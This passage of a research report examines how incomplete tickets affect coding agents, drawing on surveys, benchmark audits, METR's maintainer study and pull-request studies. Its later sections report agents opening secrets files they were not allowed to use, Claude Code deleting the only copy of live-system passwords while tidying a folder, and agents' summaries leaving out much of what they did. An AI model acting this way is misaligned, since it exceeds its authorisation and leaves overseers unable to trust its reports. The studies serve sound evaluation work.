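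Surveys suggest that the problem extends well beyond Microsoft. NaPiRE is a series of international surveys about what goes wrong in requirements engineering, the work of finding out and recording what a system should do. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 228 companies in ten countries in the 2014–15 round. A representative of each company chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21. The most common choice was "Incomplete and / or hidden requirements", which 109 companies (48 per cent) chose, and 43 of those companies said that it had been a major cause of project failure. Poor communication with the customer followed at 41 per cent. A third of companies chose requirements that were too abstract, and a third chose goals that kept changing.

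The list distinguishes problems that all look like a ticket with too little detail to the developer who receives it. Respondents most often blamed hidden requirements on inexperienced or poorly qualified staff, followed by lack of time, and a company can do something about both. They most often attributed changing goals to changes in the business and customers who did not know what they wanted, and better note-taking would not have helped with those.

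Working methods made little difference. Among large companies, 44 per cent of those using agile methods, which build software in short cycles with frequent feedback, chose hidden requirements, against 47 per cent of those that planned everything in advance. However, these percentages count companies that complained, whether about a few bad omissions or hundreds of small ones. Respondents also chose from the researchers' list. A third round of the survey in 2018 reached 42 countries, but *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (2019) warns that changes to the questionnaire often rule out direct comparison, so the surveys can't easily show whether the problem is growing.

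### Requests to coding agents

People who hand work to agents also tend to tell them very little at the start. *Programming by Chat* (2026) examined 11,579 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant inside their code editor. A third of the developers' messages were 50 characters or shorter (the invoice ticket is 36), and only 9 per cent were longer than 1,000. Many of the short messages must be replies such as "yes, go ahead", so their length is weak evidence about opening requests. But the same study, as summarised in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), found that developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went.

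In *UserSWE* (2026), which drew on the logs of a commercial coding assistant, 53 per cent of the 13,530 sessions that changed code opened with a clear symptom and no view of its cause. That may be a good ticket. "The total is wrong on invoices with a discount" identifies the fault, and the developer can look for the cause. The ticket still omits what the total should be, and there may be more than one sensible way to apply a discount. *RealSWE* (2026), which tested agents on sparse requests, advises people to state the desired behaviour when they report a bug and the motivation when they request a feature. An agent that knew the invoice export was for a particular customer's spreadsheet would at least have a reason to ask about separators.

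The largest public collection of such sessions is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from over 700 public repositories whose developers had agreed to log their work with agents. A language model sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but repeatedly corrects how the agent carries it out. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) models a simulated user on these people and describes their messages as short and casual, with requirements added over time.

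In the sessions with Claude Code, which make up most of the collection, users pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns. Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections of the work and reports that it doesn't run as pushback, so the first figure doesn't measure how often users left something out. A crash, for example, usually comes from a mistake in the code that a fuller request would not have prevented.

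Even the corrections have different causes. In one example, a user pointed out an existing data field that the agent had overlooked and could have found by reading more. In another session, the user first asked the agent to hide a command and later told it to remove the command. The opening request didn't ask for removal because the user either hadn't thought of it yet or later changed their mind. So the 46 per cent includes bugs, unread code, unstated facts and new decisions, and the labels don't show how much of each.

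The labels are also rough. In a sample of 100 prompts, the model's labels matched those of human judges 79 times on whether a prompt was pushback at all. About 16 per cent of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The tool saved no log when users abandoned an agent's work completely, so the sessions that went worst may be missing. The collection is good evidence that people specify software through conversation, as Swartout and Balzer would have predicted, but weaker evidence of how much a single message leaves out.

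### How an issue becomes a benchmark task

Benchmarks provide a different kind of evidence because they pair a fixed request with a fixed standard for judging the result. The best known is SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real changes to 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a merged pull request that included tests. The agent receives the repository as it was before the change, along with the text of the GitHub issue, and the merged change is the reference solution.

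To grade an attempt, the benchmark's software applies the agent's change and runs the tests that came with the original pull request. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes, both those that failed before the fix and those that already passed.

This procedure also makes each task an unintended measure of how much its ticket left out. Someone wrote the issue before the problem was fixed, and the tests came later with the solution, sometimes after a long discussion between the maintainers and the contributor. If the tests require something found in neither the issue nor the old code, the people involved must have supplied it in between. An agent that receives only the issue can then fail because of a requirement that no reader of the issue could have known about.

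Wilson (2021), reviewing the Microsoft study *The Secret Life of Bugs*, writes that it changed how he judges research based on project records. One of the first things he now checks is whether the researchers considered what the records did not capture. SWE-bench takes its tasks from this kind of record. In 2024, 93 professional developers screened tasks from it for OpenAI, which published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

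That version became the standard test of coding agents until OpenAI dropped it in 2026. The company had found faults in the design of the tasks and contamination, meaning that models had already seen the tasks or their solutions during training. It concluded that scores no longer meaningfully measured a model's ability to develop software. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which uses larger changes and several programming languages, and audited that benchmark later the same year.

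### Requirements that appear only in the tests

The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter that checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks that might be faulty. Two groups of reviewers then separately examined the flagged tasks.

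In one review, agents that could run the tests and explore the repository investigated each task several times. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers assessed each flagged task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before seeing any of the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation. The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

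"Broken" covers four kinds of fault, and only one is plainly a requirement missing from the ticket. OpenAI calls a prompt underspecified if it omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer. Tests are overly strict if they demand a particular implementation that the prompt didn't specify, such as an internal name that no user would see. The project's owners might have been happy with any name, in which case the ticket left out nothing they cared about. A misleading prompt points towards the wrong behaviour, so the fault is in what the ticket contains. Low-coverage tests check too little and let incomplete work pass.

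The first two kinds are hard to tell apart because in both cases the tests check for something that isn't in the prompt. They differ in whether the owners wanted it, and the files do not always show that. Reviewers disagreed about categories, and the engineers' labels overlapped with the agent review's in 74 per cent of cases. The engineers were more likely to find several faults in the same task. They considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, against 4.1 per cent in the agent review.

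OpenAI's reviewers also had to decide when a gap in the prompt mattered. They distinguished reasonable ambiguity, which a developer can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions, from true underspecification, where such study doesn't help. This is a much better standard than asking whether the prompt mentions everything, because nearly every ticket would fail that test, including many that a competent newcomer could easily complete. In the invoice example, the ticket omits the rule that only accountants may use the export, but a developer can easily infer it from the code for the invoices page.

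Nearby code can also be misleading, as with the customers page, which uses a retired library. A reviewer who saw only the repository would probably consider the invoice ticket adequately specified on that point. OpenAI's distinction works when the code's conventions are the ones its owners still want, and a reviewer can't check that from the code.

The pass rate suggests that models sometimes pass a task even when a requirement is missing. If the engineers were right, only 65.9 per cent of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4 per cent of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain 9.4 points of that, which leaves 5 points, or about 36 tasks, with some other main fault. On those tasks, the model may have guessed well, remembered the project's later code from training, or inferred something the engineers thought nobody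 could infer. Only that kind of inference would be much use to a company whose code no model has seen.

### Requirements that no test checks

OpenAI's audit looked mainly at cases where tests and prompts disagreed. Yao and colleagues, in the TestJack study, looked for requirements, stated or implied, on which the tests are silent. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the official tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the prompt requires, explicitly or implicitly, and B(G) the behaviour of the reference solution. In a well-formed task,

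B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

which means that the tests check nothing beyond what the prompt requires, and the reference solution does everything the prompt requires. It may do more, because its author had to make some choices that the prompt left open. Many of the faults OpenAI found break the first half of this condition. TestJack assumes that the condition holds and searches the space between B(T) and B(P).

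For each attempt that had passed the official tests, an auditing agent broke the prompt into separate requirements and wrote new tests for any that the attempt might violate. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a second agent agreed that the prompt required the behaviour. Of 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4 per cent) failed at least one such test.

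The tests are often to blame for that. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a music server to keep track of the image files for each album, and the prompt explicitly required a new column in the database. A model's solution omitted the column, so the server had nowhere to store the paths. It passed anyway because the only test that counted checked whether the program could find an image file in a folder. Whether a project's maintainers would accept changes that pass the tests is a separate question, and the research organisation METR has asked maintainers directly.

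In other cases the new tests exposed a gap in the prompt. Yao and colleagues describe that gap as the difference between the implicit behaviour an author intends and the part of it that a reader can infer:

Δ(P) = Bᴬ(P) \ Bᴿ(P)

Here A is the author, R is the reader, and the backslash means "except for". Under this formula, underspecification depends on the reader as well as the text, so a ticket that is complete for a colleague of ten years may be badly incomplete for an agent. Collins's relational tacit knowledge similarly depends on who lacks it.

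Nobody can directly observe what a reader can infer, so the study used the models themselves as readers. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing attempts at the task fail the new test for it. If the prompt doesn't state the requirement and more than half of the models skip it, the study classifies the requirement as ambiguous and attributes the omission to the prompt. Of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, 29 (26 per cent) had at least one ambiguous requirement. This result is more striking because the tasks were written from scratch to test agents and were reviewed, whereas the SWE-bench tasks came from old GitHub issues.

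The omissions could be very small. One task concerned a program that watches a service and announces that it has recovered after a set number of consecutive successful checks. The prompt didn't specify whether the announcement should give the count of successes from before or after the program resets its counter. With the number set to two, the reference solution reported zero, and all seven attempts that the study examined reported two. Both answers are sensible, and one more sentence in the prompt would have settled the matter. In another task, the prompt described how a log window should behave when automatic scrolling was on, but didn't define what a status flag should indicate when scrolling was off. The reference solution used one meaning, and all 30 attempts used the other.

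These authors probably made a choice while writing the solution, perhaps without noticing it, and would have accepted the alternative. It is less likely that they had a requirement in mind and forgot to mention it. The 26 per cent may therefore include some gaps that no owner would care about. The rule can also attribute an agent's fault to the prompt. Yao and colleagues point out that agents may recognise a requirement and still skip it, because their training doesn't reward behaviour that tests don't check, and that different models may share the same misreading. On the other hand, the method misses any requirement that the reference solution doesn't meet, because it discards every test that the reference solution fails.

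### From public issues to company tickets

The two audits suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of the tasks in carefully built benchmarks have a serious mismatch between the prompt and the tests or reference solution. That fraction doesn't apply to a company's backlog, where an ordinary ticket probably leaves out more. Benchmark tasks are tickets that have been selected and improved. Each one has a finished fix and tests that run, which excludes the vague requests that nobody ever took up. Raghavendra and colleagues chose SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE as examples of benchmarks with fully specified instructions, to contrast them with the way people talk to agents.

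The missing information is also likely to be in different places. Open-source contributors often live far apart and discuss their work in writing that anyone can read, so Aranda and Venolia thought their findings might apply less to such projects. In an office, the account manager who knows about the semicolons may never have written about them. An agent that searched the whole repository and every old issue could do well on a benchmark and still have no way to learn what the manager knows.

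Tests can also check only requirements that affect what a program does when it runs. Many of the billing team's reasons for rejecting a change would not show up in tests. A test would catch the retired library only if the test's author had thought to include a customer with an accented name. Other problems, such as the burden of maintaining code that nobody on the team understands, do not affect the output.

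Finally, benchmarks hide the difference between a fact that someone left out and a question that nobody had answered. By the time a task enters a benchmark, the maintainers have merged a solution, and every choice they made has become part of the reference. Suppose the head of finance decided to include cancelled invoices in the export, and a benchmark later used the invoice ticket. An auditor would see that the tests required cancelled invoices and the prompt didn't mention them, and would record a missing requirement, even though that requirement didn't exist when the ticket was written.

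## Do changes that pass the tests satisfy the people who own the code?

A project's maintainers may reject a change even if it passes every test. To find out how often this happens, METR showed agents' changes to maintainers and published the results in March 2026.

### METR's maintainer study

The changes were solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of GitHub issues that developers had screened for OpenAI. METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

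The maintainers reviewed 296 of the agents' pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged years before. METR put each change into a private copy of the repository as it stood when the issue was open, and didn't tell reviewers whether a person or an agent had written it. Reviewers either accepted the change or requested revisions, giving their main reason if they didn't accept it. They also estimated how much progress the change made towards something they could merge. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

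For the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid solution had failed the tests.

The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. In its example, a model whose changes maintainers accept 34 per cent of the time gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. The models' test scores need no adjustment because the human changes all pass the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency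 in their decisions.

The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers matters when people use test results to decide what work they can hand over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests. That fell to about 8 minutes when success meant that maintainers accepted the change.

METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better prompting might fix many of the faults. The reviewers also worked without the projects' automated checks, which no longer ran on such old versions of the code, and some may have recognised the human changes. All the agents used the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. None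 of the models was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have come out since. The maintainers' scores seemed to be rising more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for this was weaker when METR looked only at the best model of each period.

### Maintainers who refuse merged code

About 15 of the 47 human changes in the study were refused, even though someone with authority over the project had once approved each of them.

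A refusal here meant a request for revisions, which in a real project would start a conversation. On average, the reviewers put the human changes 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85 per cent of them at least four-fifths of the way there. So maintainers seem to agree fairly well on whether a change is nearly ready, but much less on whether it is finished. When METR repeated its comparison and counted four-fifths as a pass, the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests, so disagreement over finishing touches doesn't explain the gap between the tests and the reviews.

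Each change had only one reviewer, so the study can't show why the reviewers disagreed with whoever merged the code. A project's standards may have risen, or the original reviewer may have accepted a compromise for reasons the new one never heard. Some of the disagreement may be personal taste. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but one maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the difference could come from the project or from the reviewer.

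When a maintainer refuses what a predecessor approved, the disagreement is noise to someone who wants to use a maintainer as an oracle for correctness. But a maintainer is entitled to want something different from what a predecessor wanted. In that case both decisions were right when they were made, because the intended specification had changed in between.

METR's adjustment depends on how this noise works. Take a model whose changes all pass the tests. Let g be the share of them that deserve acceptance, a the chance that a maintainer accepts a deserving change, and b the chance that a maintainer accepts an undeserving one. The share accepted is then

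m = ga + (1 − g)b

Dividing m by 0.68 gives the true share, g, if a is 0.68 and b is zero, meaning that maintainers reject some deserving changes but never accept undeserving ones. If they also accepted one in ten undeserving changes, the true share for the model with 34 per cent acceptance would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41 per cent, so the adjusted score of 50 would be too high.

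The 68 per cent is also an estimate from only 47 changes. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 81 per cent by the usual formula, and METR's published standard errors leave this uncertainty out. The two gaps, 34.9 and 24.2 points, imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of issues and satisfied a maintainer on about 23 per cent. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55 per cent and about 30 points with a baseline of 81 per cent. The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, but the gap remains positive across this range.

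### Bugs and unwritten standards

A rejected change is evidence of a gap in the specification only if the agent broke a requirement that nobody had given it. If the issue clearly described the problem and the agent failed to fix it, the fault was in the code rather than the specification.

METR's reviewers sorted their refusals into three main groups. Some changes did not solve the problem in the issue or had bugs, some solved it but broke something else, and some had poor code quality, meaning the code was too wordy or did not follow the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the refusals came from functional errors rather than style, so much of the 24-point gap reflects incomplete tests and ordinary mistakes. The reasons also varied by model. METR found that Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many issues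 where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but the maintainers objected to the quality of its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

These groups only partly match the distinction between bugs and missing requirements. Some code-quality refusals don't reflect unwritten standards, because many projects publish style rules that an agent can fail to read or obey, and wordy code is poor work under almost any specification. Some functional failures, meanwhile, come from a requirement that the issue left out. If an agent's invoice export adds up the amounts wrongly, that is a bug. If it separates the columns with commas and the largest customer can only load files that use semicolons, a reviewer would probably also call that a functional failure, though nobody could have learned of the requirement from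 the ticket. The number of code-quality refusals is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many refusals reflect unwritten standards.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives a clearer case of an unwritten standard. It describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. One task asked for a function called LOG_WARNING that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and asked that the program use it wherever it prints a warning. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go to the file. The maintainer would merge the change only if every line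 went through the function. An experienced engineer might have foreseen this requirement, but the request did not spell it out.

FrontierCode tries to capture such judgements in advance. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, with a list of criteria for each. Some criteria are "blockers", which would stop a merge, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Others, such as readability, only affect the score. The developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including time spent writing tests and several sample solutions as well as stating the requirements. This gives some idea of how much work it takes to turn a maintainer's judgement of one change into something a machine can apply.

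Newer models still have trouble with these criteria. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8. The new version deliberately uses incomplete prompts and penalises, for example, an agent that fixes the reported bug but leaves the same bug in neighbouring code. These scores can't be compared directly with METR's figures, because they are weighted totals rather than shares of changes accepted, the tasks are larger, and a language model judges some criteria. The scores also mix plain errors with broken conventions, and Cognition, which owns the benchmark, sells a coding agent. Still, they show that unstated requirements remain difficult for models much more capable than those METR studied.

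Merged human code also fell short of Cognition's standards. In 80 per cent of the tasks in the second version, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and audits often found edge cases that the original had missed. In one project an agent found a security hole in the merged code. This suggests that METR's maintainers may also have refused some human changes because of real faults that the first reviewer overlooked.

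### Why live projects reject agents' changes

For a real project to merge a pull request, somebody has to review it and be satisfied with it, and the project has to still need the change. Several studies have examined rejected changes in AIDev, a large public collection of pull requests that agents made on GitHub, mostly in 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The projects merged 71 per cent of them, including 84 per cent of documentation changes, 64 per cent of bug fixes and 55 per cent of changes meant to make a program faster.

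The researchers then read the discussion around 600 failed pull requests. In 228 cases no person had meaningfully engaged with the change, and in 142 somebody else's pull request already did the same job. Another 99 failed the automated builds or tests. Only 24 proposed something the maintainers did not want, and 7 were based on a misunderstanding of the task.

Three more studies used the same collection. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covered only bug fixes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) left out pull requests on which no human had commented. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) included human contributors for comparison.

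| Study | Rejected agent changes | No review or no visible reason | Reasons that may involve a missing requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% | Unwanted feature 4%, misunderstood task 1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% | Different approach preferred 2.6%, requirements misunderstood 0.7% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | Not separated from other agent failures (36% in all) |
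| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69% | Poor design 0.9%, against the project's interests 0.7%, information out of reach 0.4% |

The last column makes missing requirements look unimportant, but this may be misleading because maintainers often close a pull request without explanation, and the objections they leave out may be exactly those that take longest to explain. Nakashima and colleagues also found no explanation for 62 per cent of rejected human changes, so the problem isn't specific to agents. Nobody can use the stated reasons to estimate how common the unstated ones are.

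*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) points out that many pull requests written by agents come from the account of a developer who often works in the repository. That developer can give the agent missing facts, or discard a bad result before any reviewer sees it. In such cases the merge rate measures the combined work of developer and agent, and is weak evidence of how an agent would do with only a ticket. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 475 of 567 changes made with Claude Code (83.8 per cent), against 516 of 567 human ones (91.0 per cent). Technical quality explained only four of the 92 rejections of Claude Code changes.

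Whether a change is accepted also depends heavily on the project reviewing it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied 941 performance fixes that agents had proposed. Projects that had merged at most 40 per cent of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33 per cent of these fixes, while projects that had merged more than 90 per cent accepted 84 per cent. No property of the fix that the study measured made as much difference. Some of this gap may arise because some projects give agents easier work or better instructions, but a merge clearly does not indicate the same quality in every project.

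A merge also doesn't prove that the owners will stay satisfied, because they sometimes undo the change later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reverted 6.1 per cent of changes by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes, though people may well have given Codex simpler tasks. Someone also has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and a change that only makes the code harder to maintain may never cause a problem that anybody traces back to it.

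### What reviewers add

Comments on pull requests show more directly what knowledge owners supply. Peralta and colleagues read 364 agent changes that projects had merged. In 15.4 per cent of them, reviewers had asked for revisions or made corrections themselves. The corrections commonly concerned missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's own conventions, rather than the change's main function. Projects merged another 79 per cent with no visible corrections, so an agent's first version is often good enough, at least for the work people choose to give it.

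Farrag searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories for the names of existing code that the pull request had not changed. At least 6.5 per cent of the comments contained such a name. In one case, an agent had written documentation about evaluating data, and a reviewer replied that the "more common pattern" was a different function, which the project already had. The agent could have found that function by searching, but it needed the reviewer to point out that people preferred it.

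The odds that a comment mentions outside code rise by a factor of 1.35, with an interval from 1.15 to 1.59, for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in a repository. Most of the increase seems to occur between small and medium-sized projects. Farrag had expected agents to need more of these comments than people do, but human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, and the evidence that agents need more was weak. Because the same developers are often responsible for both kinds of pull request, the comparison doesn't show how an unsupervised agent would do. The count also misses advice that doesn't name a piece of code, including most explanations of why the team does things a certain way.

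### What knowing the project is worth

METR had already measured the value of such knowledge in another way. In an experiment it reported in March 2025, contractors and METR's own maintainers worked on the same issues from its internal repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The contractors were competent programmers, so most of the difference presumably came from what the maintainers already knew. But that knowledge includes where things are in the code and how to run it, which an agent can find out in minutes. The ratio is therefore better evidence of how much being new to the code slows a programmer down than of how much the issues left out.

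A better-known METR trial from the same year tested AI tools with people who did have the context. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19 per cent longer, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Among several possible causes, METR listed that the tools lacked unwritten information about the repository. In its maintainer study, METR adds that the slowdown is slightly less surprising if so many changes that pass the tests still need work.

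That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a new trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considered the new data unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, to avoid working without AI. The true saving was probably larger than the estimate. Neither trial varied how much information the tools had about a project, so it remains unclear how much of the developers' time went into supplying information the tools lacked.

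## What do coding agents do when part of the specification is missing?

To isolate the effect of missing information, researchers take a task with a complete description, remove part of it or make it vague, and give both versions to the same agents. They need the complete version to grade the work, so they can simulate cases where someone left known information out of the description, but not cases where nobody has decided what the software should do.

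### Missing goals, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (2026), by Huang, Li and colleagues, is the most systematic of these experiments. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including counting the lines in a file, setting permissions on a shared directory and repairing a broken Python installation. They divided each task description into a goal (what to produce), context (which inputs, sources and tools to use) and constraints (what the agent may read or do). Each task then had six incomplete versions, each with one part either ambiguous or missing. For example, the full line-counting request asks for the number of lines in a particular file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the one with a missing goal only gives the file's location.

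Five models attempted all seven versions of every task three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run was complete if it produced the required output through the required steps, and compliant if its log showed no breach of the constraints. Huang and colleagues judged every run against the full description, including the parts the agent hadn't seen. The last column gives the average number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, as a measure of cost.

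| Version | Complete | Compliant | Both | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138 |

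An unclear goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the versions where the goal was ambiguous or missing. Stopping was often the right response, since an agent that receives no request has no task to complete.

Unclear context raised token use by about 62 per cent, probably because agents searched for possible sources and compared them. Completion still fell by 51.3 points. Strict grading may explain some of that drop, since a run had to follow prescribed steps that the versions with missing context could leave out. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a milder effect on five coding tasks. Cutting the specification down to its user story, a short statement of what a user wants and why, raised the cost by about 30 per cent but lowered the solve rate by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. Agents may be able to make up for missing detail by searching when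 the answer is in the code, but five tasks are too few to be sure.

Unclear constraints had almost the opposite effect from unclear goals, lowering completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents finished slightly more of their runs than with the full description, but every finished run broke a rule.

Results on complete descriptions did not predict results on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with full descriptions but came fourth and last of the five models when something was missing. A company that chooses an agent by its score on fully specified tasks could therefore choose badly for everyday tickets. Switching from one harness to another also had inconsistent effects, raising one model's success rate by 8.6 points and lowering another's by 8.1.

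### Finished work that breaks a rule

Somebody will notice if an agent stops because it has no goal, but an agent that breaks a rule while finishing the work may still produce output that looks exactly as it should. In one AM-Bench task, the agent has to write a report on a website's access logs. One model did this task twelve times, with either full or ambiguous constraints, and its reports were identical byte for byte. In five of those runs, the agent had broken the access rules. In one of the five, it had opened a file of internal metadata and another containing secrets, neither of which it needed.

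This is the most worrying AM-Bench result for safety, because code review and tests both check the finished change. Suppose an agent tests the invoice export by copying real customers' records into its workspace. The code in its pull request could be the same as if it had invented the test data, so a reviewer would have to read the log of its actions to find the breach. Other violations, such as using the retired library, are visible in the code, but only a reviewer who knows the rule would notice them.

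An agent's report on its work leaves out much of what the full record shows. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how well readers could answer questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. Readers with the full record recovered 92.7 per cent of the answers, while readers with only the agents' reports recovered 52.0 per cent. The gap was still 34.8 percentage points at the end of 30 successful fixes. An agent is even less likely to report breaking a rule if it doesn't know the rule exists.

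### Was the test fair?

AM-Bench's result for constraints depends partly on how its designers removed them. In the full version of a meeting-scheduling task, the request included a ban on opening protected profiles, and the description of the tool for opening them included a warning that it exposed private account details and wasn't needed. The version with missing constraints left out the ban and shortened the tool description to "Open the readiness profile for this task." Its request also included a suggestion to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which an agent could follow by opening the profile.

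The agents complied in 98.7 per cent of runs when they could see the rules and warnings, but in only 4.7 per cent when they could not, so nearly all the breaches came from not knowing the rules rather than disregarding them. The 4.7 per cent rate is not an estimate of how often agents would respect an unwritten rule in an ordinary office.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they state what the user has authorised. Removing that statement raised the share of Claude Code runs that included an unauthorised action from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. When asked to tidy a folder, for example, Claude Code deleted an old file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The rise was between 11.9 and 17.2 points for every model compared across harnesses. These scenarios also made unauthorised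 actions tempting, yet the rate was far below AM-Bench's. This suggests that the hints and softened tool descriptions account for much of AM-Bench's result, although the two benchmarks also used different tasks and models.

A careful person might have guessed that the old password file mattered, but nobody could have deduced some of AM-Bench's hidden rules. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested only unstated constraints that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 per cent of the 205 scenarios, which suggests that agents also miss constraints they could have found. However, the scenarios were general assistant tasks in worlds simulated by language models, and newer models may do better.

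AM-Bench also didn't answer requests for clarification, so it counted an agent that asked a sensible question and waited as not having finished. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing the result of each run that contained such a request with the same agent's average result on the full description. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing. Agents had asked for clarification in 31.8 per cent of the runs with missing goals and just 4.9 per cent of those with missing constraints. The lack of answers therefore explains much of the drop in success from missing goals but hardly any of the drop from missing constraints. A missing constraint is harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal because the request can still look complete.

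Only seven of the 48 tasks involve repairing software or its environment, and many of the rest are office work such as sorting email. Programming tasks may differ because a repository contains a lot of evidence about how its owners do things.

### Which gaps can an agent fill?

To find out which omissions matter, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, had a language model split complete requests into pieces and score each piece in two ways. Criticality measures how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. Both scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combine as

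priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the invoice ticket, the semicolons would have a priority of 1, because the largest customer can't use a file without them and nothing in the code mentions them. The rule that only accountants can use the export is just as critical, but an agent can discover it by reading the code, so its priority would be 0.5. The column order would have a priority of 0 if nobody minds what it is.

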